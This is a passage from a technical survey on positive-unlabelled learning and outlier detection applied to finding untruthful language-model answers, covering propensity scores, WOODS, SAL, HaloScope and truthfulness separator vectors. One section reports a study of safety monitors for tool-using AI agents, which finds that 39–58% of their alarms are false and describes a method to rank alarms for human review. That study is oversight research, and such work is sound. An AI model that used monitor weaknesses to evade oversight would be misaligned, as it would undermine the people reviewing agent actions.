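Under the selected at random (SAR) assumption, the probability that a truthful answer is labelled, e(x), depends only on features that the learner can observe. In the example, e(x) is 0.4 for easy questions and 0.05 for hard ones. Dividing the share of all answers that are labelled, 32% for easy questions and 3% for hard ones, by e(x) gives the correct probabilities that an answer is truthful, 80% and 60%.

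The same idea corrects the risk. Each verified answer stands for 1/e(x) true answers, so it counts 1/e(x) times as a positive and 1 − 1/e(x) times as a negative, while each unlabelled answer counts once as a negative. The 1 − 1/e(x) weights cancel the contribution of the unlabelled true answers, which are counted as negatives. For the detector of easy questions, this sum gives the correct error rate of 40%.

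The correction is less precise where labels are rare. Each of the 15 verified answers to hard questions counts as 20, and chance would often make that number 11 or 19. The estimated number of true answers to hard questions is therefore 300, give or take about 75. If the editors had also recorded the ten errors they found in their 25 checks of hard answers, that margin would fall to about 50.

The easiest way to obtain the propensity score e(x) is to record how the editors chose which answers to check. If they sampled at random within each level of difficulty and recorded every true answer they found, e(x) is the checking rate at each level. Without such records, only the product of e(x) and the probability of truth can be estimated from the labels. For example, a verified share of 3% could mean that 60% of answers are true and the editors checked 5%, or that 30% are true and they checked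 10%.

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) describes a practical way to learn propensity scores from the data, and reports better results than assuming SCAR when labels are selected at random given the features. Separating the two factors requires a further restriction. For example, if checking depends only on difficulty, SCAR holds among questions of equal difficulty, so α can be estimated within each level if irreducibility also holds there. The term "propensity score" comes from causal inference, which *PUe* (2026) also applies to biased PU labels.

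No such method works if the editors' choices depend on something the learner cannot observe. For example, the editors might check answers only when a certain encyclopaedia has an article on the subject, and the embeddings might not reveal this. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) states that modelling is then impossible unless the missing variables become available.

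The labelled-versus-unlabelled classifier still ranks answers correctly under the weaker assumption described earlier, but that assumption fails for the pair of answers with probabilities of 30% and 95%. Wang and colleagues classify methods for biased labels as a separate family. In their benchmark, every positive was equally likely to be labelled, so the results may not hold for a company whose editors prefer easy questions.

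### False alarms in agent monitoring

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied a severe case of biased labelling. Language-model agents carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, and a safety monitor reads the record of an agent's actions and raises an alarm if they seem unsafe. Across the four combinations of monitor and benchmark tested, between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false, and the monitors' scores barely separated false alarms from real ones. The researchers wanted to rank the alarms so that human reviewers would see the likely false ones first.

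In this study, positive means safe. The labelled positives were 40 records per combination that had triggered no alarm and were verified as safe. The unlabelled pool consisted of alarms, and its hidden positives were the false alarms. The methods trained on 249 to 949 unlabelled alarms per combination, and the researchers measured the ranking on 510 others, of which 239 were false. Training also used the features of those 510 alarms, but not their labels.

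The monitor had accepted every labelled positive and rejected every positive hidden among the alarms. A false alarm therefore had no chance of being labelled, so its propensity score was zero and could not be used as a divisor. A classifier trained to separate the labelled records from the alarms learns to reproduce the monitor's decisions, including its mistakes.

Yan and colleagues' method has four main steps:

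1. It trains a classifier to separate the verified records from the alarms, and moves the embedding of each verified record towards that classifier's boundary, so that it looks more like an alarm. A weight limits this change where it seems unreliable.
2. It trains a small network to score the verified records above the alarms, with less pressure on alarms that look safe.
3. It trains three such networks from different random starting points, and then trains a fourth to reproduce the order on which they agree.
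4. It adjusts the final order using groups of similar records.

The next table compares the results, and its last column gives the number of false alarms among the first 27 alarms in the queue (about 5% of the total). For methods that involve chance, this number is an average over three runs. A random order would put about 13 false alarms in the first 27.

| Method | Mean AUROC | False alarms in the first 27 |
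|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own score | 55.2% | 12.0 |
| nnPU | 55.2% | 12.7 |
| SAR-EM, which learns propensity scores | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| One-class classifier, trained on the 40 safe records only | 59.3% | 14.0 |
| PULDA, the best existing PU method | 59.4% | 17.0 |
| Small language model as judge | 57.2% | 18.0 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 61.7% | 22.7 |

Standard PU methods gained little from the pool. PULDA, which matches the network's average prediction to the expected share of positives, had almost the same AUROC as a classifier trained without the pool. The correction for biased labels did no better than chance at the top of the queue, which is expected when no labelled example comes from the region of interest. The new method did much better there, but its AUROC was 61.7%, so it still ranked many pairs of alarms in the wrong order.

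Yan and colleagues also divided the fraction of alarms that resemble the verified records by the fraction of verified records that do. An estimator of α would use this ratio as the share of positives among the alarms. The ratio was between 1% and 2.4%, although the positives here are the false alarms, which made up 39% to 58% of all alarms. The researchers use the ratio only to decide how many alarms to protect in the second step, not to estimate the share of positives. But they also gave the existing PU methods this figure as their value of α. A sensitivity test multiplied it by up to eight, which raised it only to between 8% and 19%. The comparison with the existing methods therefore does not show how they would perform with the correct share.

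A larger test used 4,054 alarms from another benchmark, of which 638 were false. The first 5% of the queue, about 200 alarms, contained 94 false alarms when ranked by the new method, 66 when ranked by PULDA and 34 when ranked by the monitor's own score. In the main test, using more verified records improved the ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of alarms that are false as one works down the queue, rose from 59.3% with 10 verified records to 64.4% with 40 and 66.5% with 80. A random order would give about 49%.

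A truthfulness detector could create the same problem. Suppose a company wants to find true answers among those the detector flagged. If its editors verify only answers the detector rated as reliable, the labels contain no examples of the answers the company is looking for.

### PU learning on generated text

Researchers have also used PU learning to detect machine-written text, which is a question of authorship rather than truth. A very short text, such as "Yes, of course", could come from a person or a machine, so *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) treats detection as a partial PU problem, in which the label of a short machine-written text is uncertain. It also deletes random sentences from the training texts to produce shorter examples. Deleting a quarter of the sentences worked well for both full texts and single sentences, but deleting many more made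 detection on full texts worse.

The most direct way to apply PU learning to truthfulness is to train on a model's verified true answers and an unlabelled pool of its other answers. No one seems to have published a test of this design, so the case for using PU learning to detect untruthful answers rests on theory and on results from other kinds of data.

### Normal data and a wild mixture

Research on image classifiers has produced methods for a closely related problem. A classifier trained to sort photographs into 100 categories will, once in use, also receive photographs that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising these outliers. The labelled training images are examples of normal data, and the images that arrive later form a "wild" mixture:

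P_wild = (1 − π)·P_normal + π·P_outlier

Normal images correspond to true answers and outliers to false ones, so π plays the same role as the share of untruthful answers. Unlike ordinary PU data, the normal images also have category labels, and the system must still classify them correctly. The methods assume that normal images in the wild pool follow the same distribution as the training images, which is a form of the SCAR assumption. Experiments guarantee this by splitting one dataset into 25,000 images for training and 25,000 for the pool.

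Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, introduced this use of wild data with a method called WOODS. It treats training as a constrained optimisation:

minimise the share of the wild pool that the detector accepts as normal, subject to

- the share of labelled normal images that it rejects ≤ ε
- the loss in sorting normal images into categories ≤ τ

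In the experiments, ε was 5% and τ was twice the loss of the original classifier. To see why this works, suppose a pool of 1,000 images contains 100 outliers. A detector that rejects 5% of normal images accepts 855 of the 900 normal ones. If it accepts 865 images in total, about ten must be outliers, and reducing the total further means rejecting more outliers. The company does not need to know π, whereas it would need α to compute the PU risk.

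*Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) restates a 2002 theorem for the case where ε is zero. If some classifier in the chosen family is perfect, one can pick any classifier that accepts every labelled positive and as few pool items as possible. The number of items needed in each sample is roughly inversely proportional to the target error rate.

Counts of accepted images are unsuitable for training a network, so WOODS replaces them with a smooth loss. Its score is the "energy", which is low when the classifier strongly favours at least one category:

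E(x) = −log( e^(f₁(x)) + … + e^(f_K(x)) )

Here f₁ to f_K are the classifier's outputs for the K categories. Training adds a penalty for exceeding each of the two limits and adjusts the penalties after every pass through the data. If the network still exceeds a limit by more than a small tolerance, training increases the weight of that penalty.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues proved that, for two categories, the detector comes close to the best one that satisfies the limits, as long as the family of classifiers is not too flexible for the amount of data. The sampling error in the outlier part of this bound is divided by π, so it is multiplied by ten when only 10% of the pool are outliers. Deep networks can fit random labels, and are too flexible for the bound to be very informative. The researchers argue that starting from a trained classifier and limiting the size of the weights reduces this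 flexibility in practice.

Outlier detectors are usually compared by FPR95, the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal images. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the normal data and outliers making up 10% of the pool, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.5% over five kinds of outlier. The best method in the same comparison that did not use the pool had an average of 59.6%.

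These results require the pool to contain the same kind of outlier as the test. When the test outliers were house-number photographs, WOODS accepted 72% of them if the outliers in the pool were random internet images, compared with 0.5% if the pool contained house-number photographs. This suggests that a detector trained on a model's past errors may miss new kinds of error. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also used known outliers to choose the settings, which a user with only normal data and a pool could not do.

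### SAL: separating candidate outliers, then learning

WOODS never decides which pool items are outliers. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, proposed a method that does, called SAL, for "separate and learn". It is similar to the PU methods that select likely negatives, but it selects them using gradients. The gradient of the loss on an image is a vector that describes how a small change in each of the classifier's weights would affect that loss. SAL has six steps:

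1. Train a classifier on the labelled normal images.
2. Average its gradients over those images to obtain a reference gradient.
3. For each pool image, compute the gradient as if the classifier's predicted category were correct, and subtract the reference.
4. Find the direction along which the resulting vectors extend furthest from zero, measured by the sum of their squared projections. This direction is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
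5. Score each pool image by its squared projection on this direction, and select the images above a threshold that about 95% of the labelled normal images fall below.
6. Train a detector to separate the labelled normal images from the selected ones, while continuing to train the classifier on its categories.

Suppose the gradients had only two entries. After subtraction, three normal images have the vectors (0.2, 0.1), (−0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, −0.2), and two outliers have (1.5, 2.0) and (1.8, 2.4). The top direction would be very close to (0.6, 0.8). The normal images would score about 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, and the outliers 6.25 and 9. The method depends on the outliers having large gradients in a shared direction. If the outliers were few and their gradients small, the top direction would follow the variation among normal images.

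Du and colleagues proved bounds on both kinds of selection error. SAL wrongly selects only a small share of normal images if the classifier can fit the normal data almost perfectly and both samples are large compared with its number of parameters. It misses only a small share of outliers if the same conditions hold and the outliers shift the pool's average gradient far enough from that of normal data. This distance must be at least about √π plus a term that grows with the classifier's lowest possible loss.

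This condition is harder to meet when outliers are rare. If a fraction π of the pool are outliers, the pool's average gradient differs from the average for normal images by only π times the distance between the outlier and normal averages. That distance must therefore be at least about 1/√π, which is 3.2 if 10% of the pool are outliers and 10 if 1% are. In one test with 50% outliers, Du and colleagues measured a shift of 2.49 in the pool's average, well above the required 0.71. They left out the term for the classifier's loss, which they expect to be close to zero in large networks.

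A third bound implies that the final detector's risk approaches the lowest possible risk if the selection errors are small and the samples are large. The bounds also assume a smooth loss and training that finds the lowest loss on the labelled data. They describe what happens as the data grow, and do not guarantee a particular error rate in the experiments. They contain the square root of the ratio of network parameters to labelled images. The experiments use about two million parameters and 25,000 labelled images, so this square root is about 9, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

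Measured selection errors are more informative. The next table gives them for CIFAR-100 with photographs of textures as outliers. The fourth column can be calculated from the first three.

| Outliers in the pool | Outliers missed | Normal images selected | Outliers among selected images | FPR95 of the final detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.7% |
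| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 26% | 4.8% | 99% | 5.9% |

The final detector performed about equally well in every case, even when almost half of the selected images were normal. This fits the earlier result that contamination shrinks the difference between two pools but does not change which score separates them best. The second training stage is essential, since using the gradient score alone to detect outliers gave an average FPR95 of 33.6% over the five kinds of outlier, compared with 1.9% for the full method.

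| Method | Places | Textures | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH, the best method without a pool | 68.4% | 40.9% | 42.8% |
| Outlier Exposure, which treats the whole pool as outliers | 60.2% | 27.9% | 18.9% |
| WOODS | 37.9% | 17.9% | 11.5% |
| WOODS with a separate detector network | 29.6% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| SAL | 3.5% | 5.7% | 1.9% |

The figures are again FPR95 on CIFAR-100 with 10% outliers in the pool. Nearly 90% of SAL's average advantage over the better version of WOODS comes from the outlier set made up of photographs of places. On the three sets not shown, both methods accepted at most 0.12% of the outliers.

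False answers often resemble true ones more closely than a texture resembles a photograph of an animal, so a harder test by Du and colleagues is more relevant. It used 50 of the CIFAR-100 categories as normal data and the other 50 as outliers. SAL's FPR95 rose to 29.7%, compared with 41.3% for WOODS. SAL also requires clean normal data with category labels, which a log of model answers does not provide. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) presents HaloScope as a later part of the same line of work. HaloScope does not use labelled normal data and instead estimates whether each answer is truthful from the embeddings of the unlabelled answers.

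## HaloScope: scoring membership from the geometry of embeddings

A company that has verified none of its answers can still use HaloScope (Du et al., 2024), which needs only the embeddings of the answers in the company's log. HaloScope finds the directions along which these embeddings vary most and flags the answers that lie far out along them as probably untruthful. It then trains a classifier on those provisional labels. In place of verified labels, it relies on the assumptions that embeddings carry information about truth and that untruthful answers lie further from the pool's average than truthful ones.

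### From embeddings to a score

HaloScope starts with a table in which each row is the embedding of one answer's last token. It centres the table by subtracting the average row from every row, so each row f_i describes how answer i differs from the average of the pool.

The next step is a singular value decomposition, which gives a list of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, all at right angles to one another. The position of answer i along a direction v is the dot product f_i·v. The answers are most spread out along v₁, which is the top singular vector, as in SAL. Each later direction has the largest spread among all directions at right angles to the earlier ones. The singular value σ_j of direction v_j is the square root of the sum of the squared positions along it.

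With a single direction, the membership score is the squared position, ζ_i = (f_i·v₁)². With k directions it is a weighted average:

ζ_i = (1/k)·[ σ₁·(f_i·v₁)² + … + σ_k·(f_i·v_k)² ]

A high ζ marks an answer as probably untruthful. Take five answers whose embeddings have only two entries, with (3, 2) as their average:

| Answer | Embedding | After centring | ζ with k = 1 | ζ with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
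| A, true | (1, 2) | (−2, 0) | 4 | 9.4 |
| B, true | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| C, true | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D, true | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| E, false | (7, 2) | (4, 0) | 16 | 37.5 |

After centring, the squares of the first entries add up to 22 and those of the second entries to 2. The first direction is therefore the horizontal axis, with σ₁ = 4.69 and σ₂ = 1.41. Answer E, the only false one, has by far the highest score. But the calculation doesn't use the labels, so if A to D were false and E were true, every number in the table would be the same and the method would flag the only true answer as false.

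The weights strongly favour the leading directions. Answers are already more spread out along these directions, and weighting each direction by its singular value σ increases the difference, so a direction's contribution to the pool's total score grows with the cube of σ. In the example, the second direction contributes less than 3% of the total.

### From the score to a classifier

Du and colleagues label answers in the pool as untruthful if ζ is above a threshold T and as truthful otherwise. They train on these pseudo-labels, though they expect some to be wrong.

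The classifier, the small network described earlier, is trained to minimise the average loss over the unflagged answers plus the average loss over the flagged ones, so the two sets count equally even if one is much smaller. To score a new answer, a company needs only the answer's embedding and the trained classifier. Many competing methods require sampling several answers to the same question, often ten.

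It isn't obvious why this second step should help, because the pseudo-labels are a function of the same embedding that the classifier receives. A flexible network trained for long enough would reproduce the split, including all its mistakes. Any improvement over ζ must therefore come from the parts of the split that the classifier fails to fit.

### An analysis of when the score works

Du and colleagues justify the score with a geometric argument instead of a proof. In their conference slides, truthful answers lie close to the average, and the first direction points towards the hallucinations because that direction captures the most variance. The paper links this picture to pools in which most answers are truthful. The following analysis of a simplified case, which is not in the paper, shows how much the argument depends on that condition.

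Let Δ be the vector from the mean embedding of the truthful answers to the mean embedding of the untruthful ones, and let π be the share of the pool that is untruthful. The pool's mean lies a fraction π of the way along Δ. After centring, the truthful mean is therefore at −πΔ and the untruthful mean at (1 − π)Δ. Their squared distances from the centre are π²|Δ|² and (1 − π)²|Δ|², so the untruthful mean is farther from the centre only if π is below one half.

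Now suppose that |Δ| = 10, that the first direction points along Δ, and that the positions in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation s of 5. An untruthful answer at position x scores higher than a truthful one at position y if x² > y², which happens when x − y and x + y have the same sign. With equal spreads, these two quantities are independent, which gives an exact formula for the AUROC of ζ:

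AUROC = Φ(a)·Φ(b) + (1 − Φ(a))·(1 − Φ(b))

with a = |Δ|/(s√2) and b = (1 − 2π)·|Δ|/(s√2)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z.

| π | Squared offset of truthful mean | Squared offset of untruthful mean | Variance added by the split | AUROC of ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 64 | 16 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 25% |

When half of the answers are untruthful, the score is no better than guessing, although the two classes are as far apart as in the other rows. When 80% are untruthful, it ranks most pairs in the wrong order. A company that doesn't know its model's accuracy can't tell which row applies, which is the naming problem again.

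The spread of each class also matters. On average, untruthful answers score higher than truthful ones if

(1 − 2π)·|Δ|² + (variance of untruthful answers) > (variance of truthful answers)

where both variances are measured along the first direction. If 60% of the answers are untruthful, the score can still point the right way, provided that the variance of the untruthful answers exceeds that of the truthful ones by more than 20. This could happen if there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. The reverse can happen too, and then the score may fail even when errors are rare.

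The simplified case also suggests how the second step can help. At π = 0.2, ranking answers by their position along the first direction would separate the classes with an AUROC of 92%. Squaring the position reduces this to 75%, because truthful answers far from the untruthful ones also get high scores. In a pool of 1,000 answers, a threshold of 50 flags 115 of the 200 untruthful answers and 152 of the 800 truthful ones, 124 of which lie at the end of the line away from the untruthful answers. A linear classifier trained on this split can't flag both ends. Because the flagged answers lie further towards the untruthful side on average, the classifier learns to rank answers by their position, which brings the AUROC back to 92%.

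HaloScope's classifier can learn a curved boundary, so it could learn to flag both ends, but training may stop before it does. The pool for TruthfulQA has 512 answers, which is also the batch size, so 50 passes through the data means only 50 updates. A second step of this kind amplifies the direction of the scores it starts from. At π = 0.8, a linear classifier would lower the AUROC of 25% to 8%.

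### When topic or length takes the first direction

So far the first direction has pointed along Δ, but nothing guarantees this. The split between truthful and untruthful answers adds a variance of

π(1 − π)·|Δ|²

along Δ, which is 16 at π = 0.2. Any other difference between groups of answers adds variance in the same way. Suppose half of the questions are about sport, and the mean embeddings of the two topics are 12 apart. This adds a variance of ¼ × 144 = 36, so if the answers otherwise vary equally in every direction, the first direction will mostly follow topic. Both topics then get similar scores, and ζ contains almost no information about truth. If only 20% of the questions are about sport, topic still adds 23, more than truth does, and the score flags answers about sport. Length, language or the presence of a refusal could have the same effect.

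The split adds a variance of less than 5 at π = 0.05 and about 1 at π = 0.01, so the relevant direction is especially hard to find when errors are rare. A low share of errors does help to orient the score, however. Using several directions makes it more likely that one of them relates to truth, but it also lets more topic differences affect the score.

*HARP*, a later method, derives its directions from the model's unembedding layer instead of the pool. This layer turns the final hidden state into predictions of the next token. A singular value decomposition of the layer separates a subspace for linguistic expression from one for internal reasoning, and the detector uses the reasoning subspace. These directions do not depend on π or on which topics dominate the log.

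### Spectral filters in robust statistics

HaloScope's score closely resembles a tool from robust statistics, which studies estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is corrupt. Du and colleagues describe the pool with the Huber contamination model, which comes from the same field.

Suppose a statistician wants the mean of a dataset in which a small, unknown part is corrupt. If a fraction π of outliers shifts the mean by a distance m, it must also add m²·(1 − π)/π to the variance in that direction, which is 99m² when 1% of the points are outliers. A spectral filter uses this fact to detect outliers. It finds the direction of greatest variance and compares that variance with the most that clean data could have. If the variance is too large, the filter removes the points farthest from the mean along that direction and repeats the process. Otherwise it stops, because the remaining outliers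 can't have moved the mean far.

HaloScope makes only one pass and has no such stopping rule, because it has no estimate of how much truthful answers vary. It always finds a first direction, so a threshold set to flag a fixed share of the pool would flag that share even if every answer were true.

HaloScope's task is also harder than a filter's because it has to find untruthful answers even when they barely affect the mean, whereas a filter can safely leave such outliers in. If 1% of the answers are untruthful and the class means are 10 units apart, the untruthful answers shift the overall mean by only 0.1.

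SAL, the image method with a similar score, avoids the orientation problem by centring on labelled normal data instead of the pool. In the simplified case, this would put the truthful mean at 0 and the untruthful mean at 10 for any π, and ζ would have an AUROC of about 86%. A company with a representative sample of verified answers could centre its pool on them, although there seems to be no published test of this.

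Du notes that as the share of outliers grows, SAL's bound on normal items wrongly selected as outliers rises, while its bound on missed outliers falls and then rises. Du and colleagues prove no comparable bounds for HaloScope, so the evidence for it is experimental.

### The results of 2024

The main tests used four sets of questions. TruthfulQA and TriviaQA give no supporting text, so the model has to answer from memory, while CoQA and TyDiQA-GP come with a passage. Du and colleagues reserved a quarter of each set for testing and 100 questions for validation, and the model's answers to the rest formed the unlabelled pool. The answers came from Llama-2-chat and OPT, two older families of open models from Meta. An answer counted as truthful if its BLEURT score was above 0.5.

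The table gives AUROCs for the smaller model of each family. The "best other" columns show the highest result among ten alternatives, including measuring the model's uncertainty, comparing sampled answers and asking the model about its own confidence.

| Dataset | Questions | Llama-2-7B, HaloScope | Llama-2-7B, best other | OPT-6.7B, HaloScope | OPT-6.7B, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 78.64% | 67.95% | 73.17% | 63.91% |
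| TriviaQA | 9,960 | 77.40% | 75.96% | 72.36% | 71.49% |
| CoQA | 7,983 | 76.42% | 74.70% | 77.64% | 71.23% |
| TyDiQA-GP | 3,696 | 94.04% | 80.38% | 80.98% | 75.28% |

HaloScope came first in all eight comparisons, but its lead ranged from less than 1 point to 14. A classifier trained on the true labels of the TruthfulQA pool reached 81.04%, only 2.4 points more than HaloScope. It learned from only 512 labelled answers, so its result is not an upper limit on the score a classifier could reach using embeddings. HaloScope scored lower in some later tests, described below.

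HaloScope scored higher with larger models, reaching 80.4% with Llama-2-13B and 82.4% with OPT-13B on TruthfulQA. It also did better than three alternatives on two other tasks, scoring 79.4% on sentences from model-written biographical articles and 75.8% on summaries. The best alternative, a probe trained on logical consistency, scored 76.8% and 71.4%, respectively.

The TruthfulQA test set has only about 204 answers, so an AUROC near 79% has a standard error of roughly 3 points. A second random split of the questions produced 76.4%. Two splits of the same questions can't establish statistical significance, although Du and colleagues cite the second as evidence of it. The lead of about 10 points on TruthfulQA is probably real, but the lead of 0.9 points on TriviaQA with OPT may be chance, since the standard error is about 1 point even with about 2,500 test answers.

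The results also depend on the metric used to judge whether an answer is true. When Du and colleagues replaced BLEURT with ROUGE-L, HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B fell to 74.2%. The scores of other methods changed far more. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, fell from 62.2% to 47.0%, while EigenScore, which measures how much the embeddings of sampled answers vary, rose from 51.9% to 67.3%. HaloScope still scored highest, but its lead over the best alternative shrank from 10.7 to 6.4 points.

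Du and colleagues do not report the share of untruthful answers in any of these pools. TruthfulQA targets misconceptions and OPT-6.7B is a weak model, so in some pools most answers may well have been untruthful. In the simplified case, the score would then rank truthful and untruthful answers in the wrong order, yet HaloScope never fell below 72%. Untruthful answers may have been more varied than truthful ones, or the validation questions may have happened to select settings in which the score ranked answers correctly.

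### How much each part matters

**Layer.** The choice of layer strongly affects the AUROC. With Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, the AUROC rose through the early layers, peaked around layers 8 to 14 of 32, and then declined. Du and colleagues attribute the decline to the last layers' role in predicting the next word. Summing the scores from all layers avoids having to choose one, but it reduced the AUROC from 78.6% to 65.8% with Llama-2-7B and from 73.2% to 63.0% with OPT-6.7B.

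**Place within the layer.** The embedding can come from a layer's final output or from one of its two modules. The final output worked best for Llama-2-7B. For OPT-6.7B, it reached an AUROC of only 69.0% on TruthfulQA, compared with 73.2% for the output of the feedforward module. Du and colleagues therefore used a different place for each model in their main tests. The figures in this comparison for the chosen places are identical to the main test results, which suggests that the test data influenced the choice. On TyDiQA-GP, the final output would have given OPT-6.7B an AUROC of 75.7%, barely above the best alternative's 75.3%.

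Du and colleagues varied the number of directions, k, from 1 to 10 and got the best results with a moderate number. This could be because several directions relate to truth, or because the first direction sometimes follows another property of the answers. Removing the weights σ_j had a smaller effect, lowering the AUROC for Llama-2-7B by 1.4 points on TruthfulQA and 3.8 on TyDiQA-GP.

**Size of the pool.** The results for smaller pools are erratic:

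| Answers in the TruthfulQA pool | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 73.3% |
| 200 | 76.1% |
| 300 | 75.6% |
| 400 | 73.0% |
| 500 | 75.5% |
| 512 | 78.6% |

Du and colleagues conclude that performance falls slightly with less data, and they recommend a large pool. But a pool of 400 answers did worse than one of 100, and the last 12 answers appear to add more than the previous 400. Twelve answers can hardly make that much difference, so differences of about 3 points are probably noise. The headline figure of 78.6% is the highest of the six in the table, and the other five average about 75%.

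HaloScope's second step, training a classifier, did better than using ζ directly on all four datasets with Llama-2-7B. The step also helped when Du and colleagues split the pool by semantic entropy, by the consistency of sampled answers or by a probe trained on logical consistency instead of ζ. Compared with using each of these scores directly, training the classifier added between 1.2 and 4.4 points on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP. The choice of score mattered more, since the best of the three replacements reached 69.1% on TruthfulQA, about 10 points less than HaloScope.

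Du and colleagues used directions found in the TriviaQA pool to score the TruthfulQA pool, then trained a new classifier on the TruthfulQA pool, which reached an AUROC of 76.3%. This makes it less likely that the directions follow topics peculiar to one dataset, although a property common to both, such as answer length, would also transfer. Because the classifier was trained on the new pool, the result does not show that a finished detector works on new kinds of questions. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective when the pool differs drastically from the test data.

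The way the model generated the answers in the pool had little effect on the AUROC. When the model sampled them with some randomness instead of choosing the most likely text, the AUROC was 76.6% on TruthfulQA and 93.7% on TyDiQA-GP.

### What the 100 validation questions contribute

Du and colleagues present HaloScope as needing no human annotation. But they chose the layer, k and T using the 100 validation questions, and do not state whether the answers to these questions were labelled.

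The answers used to choose a layer almost certainly had labels. Choosing a layer requires knowing which one sorts answers better, and an unlabelled pool can't provide that information, as explained earlier. The paper describes no substitute for labels at this step. In the experiments, the labels required no extra work because every question came with a reference answer. A company's log has no reference answers, so someone would have to check about 100 answers by hand, and probably check more whenever the company changed its model.

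The version of HaloScope that Li and colleagues wrote for their benchmark explicitly uses labels to choose its settings. It tries up to 15 directions and both orientations of the score, so that either high or low values can mean "untruthful", and keeps the combination with the highest AUROC on labelled training answers. It then trains a temporary classifier for each of 17 thresholds between the 10th and 90th percentiles and uses the labels again to choose the best. This is a reimplementation by other researchers, and the original experiments may have used labels differently.

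In the published description, a high ζ always means "untruthful", so the validation questions can determine the score's orientation only indirectly. If truthful answers tend to get the higher scores at one layer, the validation AUROC there will be below 50%, and the researcher will choose another layer or another k where untruthful answers do. Several of the competing methods had no such protection. EigenScore, for example, had an AUROC of 41.8% with OPT-6.7B on TruthfulQA, and reversing the score would have raised it to 58.2%.

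With 100 labelled validation answers, half of them true, the estimated AUROC of a score whose real AUROC is 75% has a standard error of about 5 points. This is precise enough to almost always choose the right orientation and to rule out a layer that does 13 points worse than another, but not to reliably distinguish between settings that differ by 2 or 3 points. The best validation result among many settings will also overstate the real performance.

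Verified true answers might work instead, if they are a representative sample. A company could use them to choose the settings by proxy AUROC, as in the evaluation of PU methods. This would fix the orientation without any confirmed errors. But when α is high, most answers in the pool are true, so the company would need many more than 100 verified answers to see a difference.

HaloScope reached 73.3% with a pool of only 100 unlabelled answers, so enlarging the pool fivefold added at most about 5 points. Because Du and colleagues did not compare HaloScope with a probe trained directly on the 100 validation answers, it is unclear how much of its performance comes from the unlabelled pool and how much from the labels used to choose its settings.

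## Adding a few labelled answers: steering vectors and pseudo-labels

HaloScope uses its 100 validation questions only to choose settings, but a company that has checked some answers can also train on them. Park and colleagues proposed the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), which trains on as few as 32 labelled answers and then adds pseudo-labelled answers from the unlabelled pool.

HaloScope also uses the embeddings unchanged. Language models learn to predict the next token, so their embeddings don't necessarily separate true answers from false ones. TSV changes the embeddings by adding one trained vector to the hidden states while the model processes a finished answer. The model's weights stay the same, and removing the vector restores its normal behaviour.

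### One vector at a middle layer

The company runs each question and its answer through the model again. At one chosen layer, TSV adds the same vector v to the hidden state h of every token:

h ← h + λ·v

The experiments used a strength of λ = 5. The remaining layers process the altered states. TSV then takes the last token's embedding at the final layer and rescales it to length 1, which gives a point r on the unit sphere.

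Adding the same vector v to every answer can separate true answers from false ones because the later layers are nonlinear, so v can move the final embeddings of a true and a false answer in different directions. If those layers were linear, v would shift all the final embeddings equally and leave the differences between them unchanged. Park and colleagues got the best results at early-middle layers, roughly the 4th to the 10th of 32, which leaves many layers for this effect to build up.

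Each class has a prototype, μ_T for true answers and μ_F for false ones, which is also a point on the sphere. The probability that an answer is true depends on which prototype is closer:

p(true | r) = exp(κ·μ_T·r) / ( exp(κ·μ_T·r) + exp(κ·μ_F·r) )

The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. With κ set to 10, as it was here, an answer with cosines of 0.5 to the true prototype and 0.3 to the false one has an 88% probability of being true. The formula follows if the two classes are equally common and each has a von Mises-Fisher distribution (the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere) with the same spread.

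Training maximises the likelihood of the known labels, which means minimising

L = −(1/N)·Σ log p(label of answer i | r_i)

over the N labelled answers. Each pass makes two changes. A gradient step adjusts v so that the labelled answers move towards the prototype of their own class and away from the other. Each prototype then moves slightly towards the mean of its class, keeping 99% of its old value. Both v and the prototypes start at random, and the first stage ends after 20 passes.

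### Pseudo-labels by optimal transport

The second stage assigns pseudo-labels to the pool. TSV requires these labels to match given class shares, w_T and w_F, because a classifier trained on 32 answers may be biased towards one class. If every answer with a probability of truth above one half were labelled true, such a classifier could label 90% of a pool true when only 60% is.

Optimal transport is the problem of moving material from a set of sources to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost. Here each of the M pool answers is a source with mass 1/M, the two classes are the destinations, and sending an answer to a class that the classifier considers unlikely is expensive. Let P_mc be the classifier's probability that answer m belongs to class c, divided by M, and let Q_mc be the mass that answer m sends to class c. The problem is to minimise

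−Σ_m Σ_c Q_mc·log P_mc − ε·H(Q)

subject to

- Q_mT + Q_mF = 1/M for every answer m
- Σ_m Q_mc = w_c for each class c

The first constraint makes each answer's label shares add up to 100% across the classes. The second fixes each class's total across all answers. H(Q) is the entropy of the assignment, which is higher when the labels are more evenly split. Its weight ε is only 0.05, so most shares are close to 0% or 100%.

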